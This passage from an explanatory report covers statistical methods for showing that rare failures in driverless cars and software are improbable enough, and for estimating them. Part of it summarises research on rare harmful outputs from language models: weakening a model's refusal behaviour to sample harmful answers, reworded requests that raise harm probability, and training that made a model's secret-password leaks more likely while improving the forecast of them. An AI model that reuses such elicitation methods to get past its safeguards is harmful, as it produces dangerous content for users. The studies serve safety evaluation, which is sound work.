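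The connection is a probability that the software is fault-free, meaning that it contains no design mistake able to cause a failure of the kind in question. If that probability is *P*, and faulty software would fail with probability *q* on each demand, the chance of surviving *n* independent demands is

*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*n*.

The second term shrinks as *n* grows, but the first does not. An assessor who is 99% sure that the software is fault-free can therefore be at least 99% sure that it will never fail. Fault-free software corresponds to ε = 0 in the two-point calculation.

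*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) offers this as a theory of how aircraft certification works in practice. The industry's software standard sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical of the four levels the paper lists. Meeting more objectives may justify more confidence that the software has no faults, but it does not measure a lower failure rate. The paper proposes experiments to test the theory, including asking certifiers whether they find it plausible.

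Careful development does not always produce fault-free software. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives two examples. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

For a learned system, few assessors would give *P* a substantial value. One way around this is to pair the learned component with a simpler conventional subsystem that can bring a car to a safe stop, and to base the prior on that subsystem. Zhao and colleagues called this part of the solution in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier version of their work. But the subsystem can't prevent an accident unless it detects the hazard in time, and Bishop and colleagues warn that some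 hazards are hard to detect. They also warn that estimating how well a safety subsystem works requires considering the particular car it protects.

### From 275 million miles to 69 million

Zhao and colleagues applied the two-point calculation to driverless cars. The requirement *b* is the human fatality rate, and the developers' target ε is 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% sure before road testing that the cars meet this target needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% confident that they match human drivers, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's classical answer was 275 million.

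Most of the reduction in testing comes from the extraordinary belief that cars with little or no record on public roads are 90% likely to be 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simulation, verified safety subsystems and experience with similar products could support this belief, but they say more research is needed on how to make it strong enough.

The calculation becomes much stricter after a death. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a rate below one fatal event per 10^15 miles, since a tyre may burst however good the software is. The least favourable prior puts the good cars at that floor, where a death is almost impossible, so a single death counts heavily against the belief that the cars are good. After one death, the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles to show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles. A uniform prior,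 which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, would require 1.15 billion.

### When the type of failure matters

Failure records often give the number of failures but not what went wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines whether an assessor can safely rely on such a count. Its example is a monitor inside a driverless car that checks each manoeuvre the driving software proposes, then either allows it or intervenes. A false positive is an unnecessary intervention, and a false negative is a dangerous manoeuvre that the monitor allows. Each check is one classification, and the assessor wants to bound the probability that a classification is wrong in either way.

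Reviewers can usually tell whether an allowed manoeuvre was safe by looking at what happened next. After an intervention, they have to work out what would have happened without it, since a car that braked and stayed safe may not have needed to brake.

Salako and Muhammad prove four theorems, each of which gives the lowest justifiable confidence for one combination of log and prior belief. The log either separates false positives from false negatives or gives only their total. The assessor believes either that the total error probability has a lower bound or that each type of error has its own lower bound.

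In the example, the assessor is 90% sure at the start that the monitor meets its target of at most 1.09 errors per 10 billion classifications. The lower limit on the rate of each error type is one per 10^15 classifications. As long as the monitor makes no errors, all four theorems require the same number of classifications for 95% confidence in a given bound, so logging error types would not reduce the testing needed.

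The theorems can require very different amounts of further testing after a failure. Suppose the monitor completes about 900 billion classifications without error, which supports some bound at 95% confidence, and then makes one error. The table shows how many more error-free classifications would restore 95% confidence in the same bound.

| Prior belief | Log gives only the total | Log separates the types |
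|---|---|---|
| The total error probability has a floor | about 10 billion | no number is enough |
| Each type of error has its own floor | about 10 billion | about 10 trillion |

Suppose the error was a false positive. If the probability of each type of error has its own floor, the least favourable possibility is a good monitor whose errors are nearly all false negatives. Such a monitor would produce a false positive only once in 10^15 classifications, so one false positive is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. Without a separate floor, a good monitor might never produce false positives, so a single one permanently reduces the lowest justifiable confidence to zero. An assessor who has only the total can't draw either conclusion, because the calculation has no separate probabilities for the two types.

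If 10,000 cars each ran the monitor ten times a second, day and night, they would complete 10 billion classifications in 28 hours and 10 trillion in about three years. An assessor with the less detailed log could therefore declare confidence restored years too early, even using a method designed to be conservative.

The gap is this large only because the error-free record was so long. If the record were 69 million error-free classifications instead of 900 billion, the same formulas would require about 1.5 billion further classifications with either kind of log, provided that each type has a floor.

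Salako and Muhammad offer a way to handle logs that don't give error types. The assessor calculates the confidence for every possible split of the total errors and reports the lowest. With two errors, the possible splits are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each. If the assessor can't justify a lower bound for each type, the lowest confidence is zero.

The paper acknowledges that it does not model mistakes in the ground-truth labels. If the monitor allows a dangerous manoeuvre and reviewers also miss it, the calculation counts it as a success. The paper also gives no way to convert errors per classification into accidents per mile.

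### Tests that depend on each other

Like the classical bounds, all these calculations assume that tests are independent. An assessor may think independence likely but not certain. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes this doubt among the assessor's stated beliefs.

Their model uses *x*, the probability of failure on demand, and λ, the probability that another failure follows a failure. The tests are independent if λ equals *x*, and failures cluster if λ is greater. In the extreme case of λ = 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test, so its chance of a clean record is 1 − *x*, however many tests are run. In that case, a system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands on average would have about a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests in a row.

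In Salako and Zhao's example of a nuclear protection system, the assessor starts with a 5% belief that successive tests are positively correlated. As failure-free tests accumulated, the lowest justifiable confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. It fell because a very long clean record is easier to explain by tests that were too easy, or an oracle that missed failures, than by independent tests of a system with even a small failure probability.

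A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the reliability claim they support. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers 100,000 tests without failure on a system that developers hoped would fail at most once in 100,000 demands. If the assessor is certain the tests are independent, they can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 4.7 in 100,000. If they hold a 0.35% prior belief that the tests are positively correlated, the 99% bound rises to 1 in 10.

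Confidence does not fall towards zero if the assessor sees a real chance that the system is fault-free, because a fault-free system would also produce an endless clean record. If the assessor starts 70% sure that the system is fault-free and has a 5% belief that test outcomes are positively correlated, confidence rises towards about 93% and stays there. A few recorded failures also prevent the fall, because they rule out the extreme case in which every test has the same outcome. Given enough later successes, an assessor can end up more confident in a system that failed occasionally than in one that never failed.

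This is a worst-case result because it places all the doubt on the most extreme form of dependence. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to look for separate evidence against the pessimistic explanations; they do not recommend less testing. Assessors could, for example, give the oracle outputs already known to be wrong and check that it rejects them.

Salako and Muhammad ran a similar check on their monitor, using a model in which each outcome can depend on the previous one. Confidence was highest when the calculation assumed independence, and it eventually fell towards zero in every version that included some doubt about independence. Even this check leaves out some kinds of dependence. Salako and Zhao note that their model cannot represent failures that recur with the seasons, or a software update that changes the failure probability partway through the test.

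### Does the evidence survive an update?

Les Chambers, a systems engineer, thinks earlier evidence does not reduce the testing needed. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, he argues that changing a line of code or a neural network parameter invalidates any claim based on earlier operating hours. His example is Cloudflare's outage of 2 July 2019, when one bad firewall rule took down a large part of the internet.

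Zhao and colleagues let an assessor count some of the old version's record by stating a probability that the new version is at least as safe. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles that the earlier calculation required. The table shows how far the new version must drive without a death to reach the same 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Extra fatality-free miles |
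|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

In the last row, the new version needs more miles than the old one did because the assessor had direct evidence that the old version met the developers' target, but has only an 80% belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. An assessor who had equally strong direct evidence for the new version could do better by starting afresh.

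A longer record for the old version doesn't always help either. At first, more safe miles suggest that both versions are good. Eventually they show that the old version is extremely safe, which makes it easier for the new one to be worse. With 80% confidence that the update did no harm, the number of extra miles needed falls at first as the old version's record grows, then rises without limit.

The same calculation applies when an unchanged system moves to a new environment. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a car that had driven in autumn and winter and would next drive in spring and summer. Difficult situations made up 14% of the winter scenarios and 9% of the summer ones, so they were 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace only about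 120 summer ones. They left software updates to future work.

Zhao and colleagues reject a developer's long trend of improvement as a basis for safety decisions, because any update can break the trend, and a forecast based on earlier versions won't reveal the break until the next failure. Chambers is right that an update can invalidate old evidence, and the table shows how quickly that evidence loses value even when the assessor is fairly sure that the update did no harm. An assessor who wants to keep counting miles driven before the update needs specific evidence about what the update changed.

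### Confidence bootstrapping

Developers often start with a few copies of a system and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this confidence bootstrapping, and have calculated how quickly a fleet can safely grow. They start with *P*, the probability that the system is fault-free, and make the least favourable assumption about everything else. Past operation without a mishap then supports a given level of confidence over a limited amount of future operation, which they call the confidence horizon.

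The table gives the value of *P* needed for 95% confidence that no mishap will occur before the horizon. The last column converts the horizon into calendar time for a fleet that grows at a constant rate, and so reaches the horizon sooner than a fleet of fixed size.

| Horizon, as a multiple of past operation | *P* needed | Horizon in calendar time, growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.10 × time elapsed |
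| 1 | 82% | 0.41 × time elapsed |
| 5 | 92% | 1.45 × time elapsed |
| 100 | 95% | 9.05 × time elapsed |

An operator who is 82% sure that a system is fault-free can, after a year without mishaps, be 95% confident of another mishap-free year with the same fleet. To be 95% confident of the next 100 years, the operator would have to be almost 95% sure at the start that the system is fault-free, so the year of operation would add almost nothing.

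Bishop and colleagues describe a special-purpose vehicle that works in a restricted area, with *P* at 92%. Five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap. This gives 120 vehicle-months of experience and a horizon of 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for the same five vehicles. The manufacturer then begins adding ten vehicles a month, and the horizon drops to about 10 months. If the manufacturer instead adds three a month for the first year of production, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

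Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to be very confident that a car on public roads has no faults. They use an approximation that is valid only for a pilot short enough that even a car with a small failure probability would be unlikely to have a mishap. Given 80% prior confidence that accidents happen no more than once per 100 million kilometres, and a requirement of 90% confidence that there will be no mishap, the fleet can grow from one car to three and then nine over three months.

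Rushby and colleagues described a similar process for aircraft. They suppose that a new airliner might make 1,000 test flights, while a successful type may make 100 million or more flights in its lifetime. The tests can't support a prediction over that many flights, but they may support one over the first six months with a small fleet. If those months pass safely, the added experience supports a prediction over the next six months with a larger fleet.

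This process limits the risk at each stage, but it doesn't remove the risk that the system was faulty from the start. With *P* at 92%, there is an 8% chance that the system has a fault that will eventually cause a mishap, and people who use or encounter the system are exposed to that risk. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept such early uncertainty only if the developer can rely on feedback after deployment to reduce it quickly. Bishop and colleagues would prefer to count potential accidents as mishaps too, but concede that assessors may have to count only serious accidents, because those are the ones people report. If a mishap goes unreported, the horizon keeps growing when it should shrink.

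### Are the priors made up?

Critics object that a prior is somebody's opinion expressed as a number. In his slides *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini describes their view that engineers should stop making up numbers and put their effort into good design and hazard analysis, and he calls it "wrong".

The main reply is that people already act on such opinions. Nobody puts a driverless car on a public road without some confidence that it is safe, and writing down that confidence lets others challenge it. Bishop and colleagues argue that leaving doubt out of formal safety claims deprives decision makers of a basic check for errors.

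Assessors can also base the numbers partly on experience. Bishop and colleagues propose studying how often past safety claims turned out to be wrong, and by how much. Rushby and colleagues would ask certifiers to consider 100 programs that had met a given set of objectives and estimate how many would ever fail because of a mistake those objectives were meant to exclude. When the evidence leaves a range of defensible values, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation across the range to see whether the conclusion changes.

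These replies justify stating a prior, but they don't show that anyone can state it accurately. Salako and Zhao call obtaining sound priors from experts an open problem. In slides from a 2023 workshop, Strigini wondered whether keeping doubt about a claim separate from the official probability might have social advantages, because it might prevent some forms of corruption. The concern is reasonable, because conservative Bayesian inference protects against unjustified detail in a prior but not against an inflated θ. In the driverless-car calculation, raising θ from 10% to 90% removes 407 million miles of testing, so a company that wants its car approved should not choose θ.

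## Can simulation and targeted sampling measure failures too rare to observe?

Engineers can also reduce the testing they need, without relying on prior beliefs, by learning more from each test. In a simulator they choose the conditions, so they can run mostly hazardous cases and then correct the results for oversampling them.

Plain random testing draws cases as often as they occur in use, so most tests find no failure. If a driverless car fails on one trip in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 random trips will contain no failure. Estimating the failure rate to within 20% requires about 96 failures, which would take about 960,000 trips.

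### Running hazardous cases more often

Importance sampling draws hazardous cases more often than they occur in use and gives each one a smaller weight to compensate. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that trip *x* occurs in use, and let *F*(*x*) be 1 if the car fails on that trip and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is the sum of *p*(*x*)*F*(*x*) over all possible trips. If the tester draws trip *x* with a different probability *q*(*x*), multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

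μ = Σ *p*(*x*)*F*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *F*(*x*).

The last expression is an average over trips drawn from *q*, in which each failure has weight *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) instead of 1. The tester can draw trips from *q*, add up the weights of those that fail, and divide by the total number of trips drawn. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as *q* gives some probability to every trip that can occur under *p* and end in failure.

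Suppose thick fog affects 1% of trips, and a car fails on 1 in 100 foggy trips and never in clear weather. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. A tester simulates 10,000 trips, half of them foggy, and gives each foggy trip a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 to correct for the extra fog. About 50 of the 5,000 foggy trips fail. Their weights add up to 50 × 0.02 = 1, and dividing by 10,000 trips gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. The 95% margin of error is about 28% of that rate either way. Plain testing would need about 500,000 trips to get the same margin.

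The ideal *q* would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in use. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single trip would give the exact answer. But constructing this *q* requires knowing the failure rate, so testers have to approximate *q*.

### A precise estimate that is six times too low

Suppose the car also fails on half of all trips into low sun, which make up 0.1% of trips. This adds 5 failures per 10,000 trips, for a true rate of 6 in 10,000. A tester who hasn't thought of low sun simulates only fog and clear weather, and still reports 1 in 10,000 with a margin of 28%. Simulating more trips would narrow the margin but not correct the estimate. Testing the car on 10,000 random trips would have done better, because about ten would be into low sun and about five of those would fail.

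A common check would not reveal the mistake. If *q* covers every kind of trip, the weights of all trips, failed or not, should average 1. In this example they average 0.999, and 10,000 trips are too few to distinguish that from 1.

A sampler can also satisfy the condition for an unbiased estimate and still be useless. If it draws low sun once per million trips, each such trip has a weight of 1,000. About 99% of sets of 10,000 trips contain no low sun, and the tester reports a failure rate of roughly 1 in 10,000. In about half of the remaining sets, a single low-sun failure adds 1,000 / 10,000, raising the estimate to about 1 in 10. The estimates average exactly 6 in 10,000 over all possible sets of trips, but almost none of them is close to that figure.

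Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They warn that an estimate can collapse even when the sampler finds many more failures than plain testing would, so a high count of simulated failures is not evidence that the estimate is sound.

### Multiplying the stages towards failure

Splitting, which engineers also call subset simulation, divides the path to a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common. It needs a score that rises as a simulation gets closer to failure. If *L*₁, *L*₂, … are increasing levels of the score, and the last one is failure, then

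P(failure) = P(reach *L*₁) × P(reach *L*₂, given *L*₁) × … × P(failure, given the level before it).

For a car, the score could be how close it comes to a pedestrian, with levels at 5 metres, 2 metres, 1 metre and contact. The tester simulates 1,000 trips and finds that 100 come within 5 metres. The tester discards the rest, copies the 100 until there are 1,000 again, and varies each copy at random, ensuring that it still comes within 5 metres. If 100 of these come within 2 metres, and the next two stages give the same proportion, the estimated probability of contact is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000 trips.

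This takes about 4,000 simulations if varying each copy takes one simulation. If the varied copies behave like fresh random trips, the estimate has a standard error of about 19%. Plain testing would need about 280,000 trips for the same error. For a failure that happens once in 100 million trips, splitting would need eight stages instead of four, and plain testing would need 10,000 times as many trips as before.

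The varied copies often don't behave like fresh trips. If they stay too close to the originals, the tester may thoroughly explore one way a failure can happen and miss the others. The score can also mislead when a failure comes without warning. A car whose software suddenly freezes may hit a pedestrian on a trip that looked ordinary a second earlier, and splitting would probably have discarded that trip at the first stage.

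### Samplers that learn where to look

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues tried to make splitting work when failures occupy an awkwardly shaped part of the range of conditions (*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, 2020). They replaced the hard levels with a penalty that gradually favours dangerous simulations, used the slope of the safety score to steer towards failure, and trained a neural network to make each stage overlap more with the next.

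They gave every method the same number of simulator runs and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows the average squared relative error, where lower is better.

| Simulated system | Failure probability | Plain testing | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 in 100,000 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| First rocket design, landing in wind | 2.3 in 100,000 | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
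| Second rocket design, landing in wind | 24 in 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Splitting was far better than plain testing for the first rocket but worse for the hill-climbing car, whose failures lay in a thin, irregular region hard to explore with small random changes. Testers therefore can't assume that a method will do well on a new system just because it did well on another.

Other researchers had formally proved that the hill-climbing controller would reach its target from any starting position in a stated range if the car started at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, which the proof didn't cover, and the controller sometimes failed.

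They also compared two AI racing drivers with almost identical average scores, 903 and 899. The driver that averaged 899 was less than half as likely to have a disastrous race, with a probability of about 1 in 100,000 compared with 2.5 in 100,000 for the other. Plain testing with the same budget was too imprecise to tell the two apart.

Shuo Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the simulated vehicles around a driverless car to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. The training used only safety-critical moments, because uneventful driving would have dominated it. They then drove a real car on test tracks among these simulated vehicles and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. The importance weights came from a model of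 how people normally drive, so an error in that model would carry over into the estimated crash rate.

### Proving most inputs safe and sampling the rest

For conventional software, testers can sometimes replace sampling with proof. Symbolic reasoning treats a program's input as an unknown, works out which inputs lead down each branch, and uses an automatic solver to prove what happens there. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines this with sampling in a tool called DiSE.

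The paper's example is a safety monitor whose input is usually a small number. The program always reports "safe" for inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of use. For larger inputs, the answer depends on a condition too complex for the solver. Plain sampling would draw an input of 50 or more only about once in 176 tries. DiSE uses one solver query to prove that inputs below 50 are safe, then samples only from inputs of 50 or more.

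At each step, DiSE either samples a region further or splits it and tries to prove something about the parts, choosing whichever should reduce the uncertainty more for the computation required. The remaining uncertainty is the sampling error in the regions DiSE has sampled plus the total probability of the regions it has neither sampled nor resolved by proof. This sum is the half-width of the interval DiSE reports, which is the distance from its estimate to either end.

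Ray and Thakkar prove that the interval contains the true rate with at least the stated confidence, no matter when the tester stops. Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the tester fixed the number of tests in advance. Someone who watches the results and stops when they look good will be wrong more often than the stated confidence implies. DiSE uses intervals that hold at every sample size at once, which makes them somewhat wider.

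The benchmarks were twelve textbook routines, four pieces of production code, and 126 programs from SV-COMP, a software verification competition. The table gives results for the competition programs, each with a budget of 2,000 samples.

| Method | Median half-width | Programs with an exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Symbolic reasoning only | 0.043 | 51 |
| DiSE | 0.0030 | 59 |

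DiSE did at least as well as symbolic reasoning alone on 121 of the 126 programs. It gave a better interval than sampling alone on 64 programs and a worse one on 62, so it had almost no overall advantage in width. Sampling did well because in many of these programs the condition under test almost never occurred.

DiSE's advantage was much larger when failures were rare and concentrated in one region. It needed about 520 samples to decide whether a failure rate of about 0.7% was above or below a limit. Plain sampling had not reached a decision after 200,000 samples when the limit was within 0.05 percentage points of the true rate. Ray and Thakkar also calculate that supporting a one-in-a-billion claim by sampling alone would take 3 billion runs without failure, by the 3/*n* rule. If the solver can prove all but a thousandth of the operational profile safe, 3 million runs in the remaining part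 are enough.

DiSE could handle 126 of the 601 programs. The others used unsupported features, took no variable input, crashed during analysis or ran too long. The competition doesn't specify how often each input occurs, so Ray and Thakkar assigned every program the same input distribution, which favours small numbers. The results show that the method works on small integer programs, but they aren't failure rates for software in real use.

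Neural networks are much harder to verify formally. The National Academies found that the best verification methods worked on networks orders of magnitude smaller than current perception systems, and judged it infeasible to extend them to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. For now, a method like DiSE is better suited to the conventional code around a learned component, such as a routine that stops the car.

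### Rare inputs to language models

Researchers have had to rely on sampling for language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simple version of the problem: how often a small model chooses a particular token (a word or part of a word) next when given random text from a known distribution. Wu and Hilton selected tokens that came up between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each type.

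Two of their four estimators used importance sampling. One raised the probability of individual input tokens that pushed the model towards the target. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could find combinations of tokens that mattered together.

The other two recorded the model's internal state or its scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolated, so they didn't need to find an input that produced the target. The better of them, quadratic logit decomposition, split each recorded state into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, turning *n* recordings into *n*² artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts vary independently. The other, which was the simplest estimator, fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the top score, then calculated how often the target should score highest.

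Both importance samplers beat quadratic logit decomposition, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. But the raw estimates were often zero, which Wu and Hilton's scoring formula couldn't handle, so they adjusted each estimator's output with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities in real use. The ranking shows which estimators carried useful information, but not how far a developer could have trusted the unadjusted estimates.

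Parulekar and Liu devised a score that allows estimates of zero and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. They also applied splitting to the model's internal states instead of its input text. When both kinds of error counted about equally, their method beat quadratic logit decomposition on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition could score better because it tended to overestimate. A safety assessor might reasonably prefer it for that reason, although it may not overestimate beyond these small models.

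### Rare answers to the same prompt

Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce thousands of refusals and then a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

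To reduce the number of samples needed, they made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal state away from refusal. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. The results matched those of brute-force sampling but took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

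They checked the method only on requests for which brute-force sampling had found at least one harmful answer. Its accuracy on those requests is encouraging, but is little evidence of its accuracy on requests whose harmful answers are rarer than about 1 in 10,000. For these rarer cases, the unsafe version could miss the kind of answer that matters.

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, down to one in a billion, by choosing events whose true probabilities they could establish separately. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event, then sampled from the copy. Training can make the copy concentrate on a few easy ways of producing the event, so they monitored the samples' weights and held the copy closer to the original when a few weights began to dominate. These steps help only with failures that the copy still produces, because a failure missing from the samples has no weight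 to monitor.

For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, after accounting for training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, a small, old model, 95% of repeated estimates for the rarest events were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, averaged across events. This is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to show that an update has halved the failure rate.

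### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Importance sampling works by causing failures, which may be dangerous if the system under test can do serious harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure and extrapolate. They call a prompt's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*.

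They convert this into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are among the test prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that these points often lie close to a straight line. They extend the line to forecast the score of the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

For example, suppose 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line means that it keeps shrinking by a third at each step, to 2.67 for 1 prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for 1 in 100,000. The riskiest prompt in 100,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, even though no test prompt came near that.

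Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts requesting instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 such prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

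Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence because that takes little compute, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. A smaller test sampled whole answers, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer instead of the probability of the fixed sentence. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. The test was easy because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first, and because the split was random, so rewordings of the same request probably appeared in both.

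In a later test, reported in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

Such a forecast can fail if the test set lacks a rare kind of input. If one prompt in 100 million causes a failure, a test set of a million prompts will probably contain none of them, while ten billion prompts in deployment will include about a hundred. The line then describes only the common prompts. This is the low-sun problem again, and fitting the line more carefully can't solve it, because scores on common prompts may contain no information about the rare kind.

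Schwarzer and Niekum propose training a model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. But when the training had no safeguard against making the model riskier, the forecast improved while the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. An accurate forecast therefore does not show that a model is safe, and training a model on its own safety measure can make that measure less trustworthy. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking trained models with measurements not used in training.

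### What the calculation takes for granted

All of these methods depend on the operational profile. If fog affects 3% of trips instead of 1%, the car in the first example fails 3 times in 10,000 trips instead of once, and the 28% margin does not account for this mistake. A tester who notices it can triple the weight of each foggy trip without running new simulations. Ray and Thakkar's guarantee also assumes that the tester knows the input distribution exactly, and they leave uncertainty about it to future work.

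For a chatbot, the profile includes the wording of each request. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. One request had an estimated 1 in 8 million chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, but its riskiest rewording had a 28% chance. Even a precise probability for one prompt is therefore very weak evidence of the failure rate per million sessions.

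A simulator also has to reproduce the conditions that cause failures. If the simulated camera works better in fog than the real one, the car might fail on 1 foggy trip in 100 in simulation but on 1 in 20 on the road. Sinha and colleagues warn that such gaps could make people overconfident in the system. Engineers can compare a simulator with road data on common events, such as hard braking, but a match on those doesn't show that the simulator is accurate for rare events.

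Testers can run a chatbot on single prompts without a simulator, but they need one for an AI agent that works with people, files and websites, because these respond to the agent's actions. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to conversations with a simulated user, which would make the estimate depend on how realistically that user behaves.

Targeted sampling also needs a test that recognises failures, and it can make a faulty test more harmful. Angell and colleagues used an AI judge to label harmful answers, and used the flagged answers to choose the settings of their unsafe model. If the judge can't recognise some kind of harm, the estimate leaves it out, and the sampling isn't directed towards it either.

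As in Strigini's airliner example, a small doubt about the evidence can outweigh a very low stated rate. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a hazard that causes one failure per 100,000 trips, that doubt adds one in 10 million to the risk per trip, which is 100 times a simulated rate of one in a billion. Only evidence about the simulator, not more simulation, can reduce this added risk.

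## What happens to the figure when the monitor misses failures?

An operator's log can leave out failures, just as a simulator can leave out hazards. The earlier bounds assume that the log contains every failure and no false alarms. With a real monitor, the logged rate differs from the true rate.

### From the true rate to the recorded rate

Let λ be the true failure rate, *s* the monitor's sensitivity and φ the number of false alarms per hour. If the operator records every alarm as an event, the recorded rate is

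*r* = *s*λ + φ,

and the reported mean time between events is 1 / *r*. The false-alarm rate φ is the number of acceptable cases that the monitor checks per hour, multiplied by 1 minus its specificity.

Suppose a system fails 10 times per million hours, so its true mean time between failures is 100,000 hours. A monitor with 80% sensitivity and no false alarms records 8 of the 10 failures, and the operator reports a mean time of 125,000 hours. If sensitivity then falls to 40%, the monitor records 4 failures and the operator reports 250,000 hours. The reported mean has doubled, but the system fails as often as before.

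The table shows these two cases and three others. All counts are per million hours.

| True failures | Sensitivity | False alarms | Recorded events | Reported mean, hours | True mean, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 0 | 8 | 125,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 40% | 0 | 4 | 250,000 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 40% | 0 | 8 | 125,000 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 80% | 2 | 10 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 80% | 6 | 10 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

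With 20 failures and 40% sensitivity, the operator reports the same mean of 125,000 hours as with 10 failures and 80% sensitivity, although the system fails twice as often. With 10 failures and 2 false alarms, the reported mean is correct only by accident, because the false alarms offset the 2 missed failures. An engineer who investigated all 10 events would find 8 failures and miss the other 2. In the last row, extra false alarms hide a real improvement.

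False alarms also cap the reported figure. At 6 false alarms per million hours, even a system that never failed would have a reported mean of only about 167,000 hours. As a system gets safer, false alarms make up a larger share of its log.

If the monitor's sensitivity stays constant and there are no false alarms, the recorded trend is still correct. When the recorded rate halves, the true rate has halved too. But the operator can't tell from the count alone whether sensitivity has changed.

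### How much an empty log can prove

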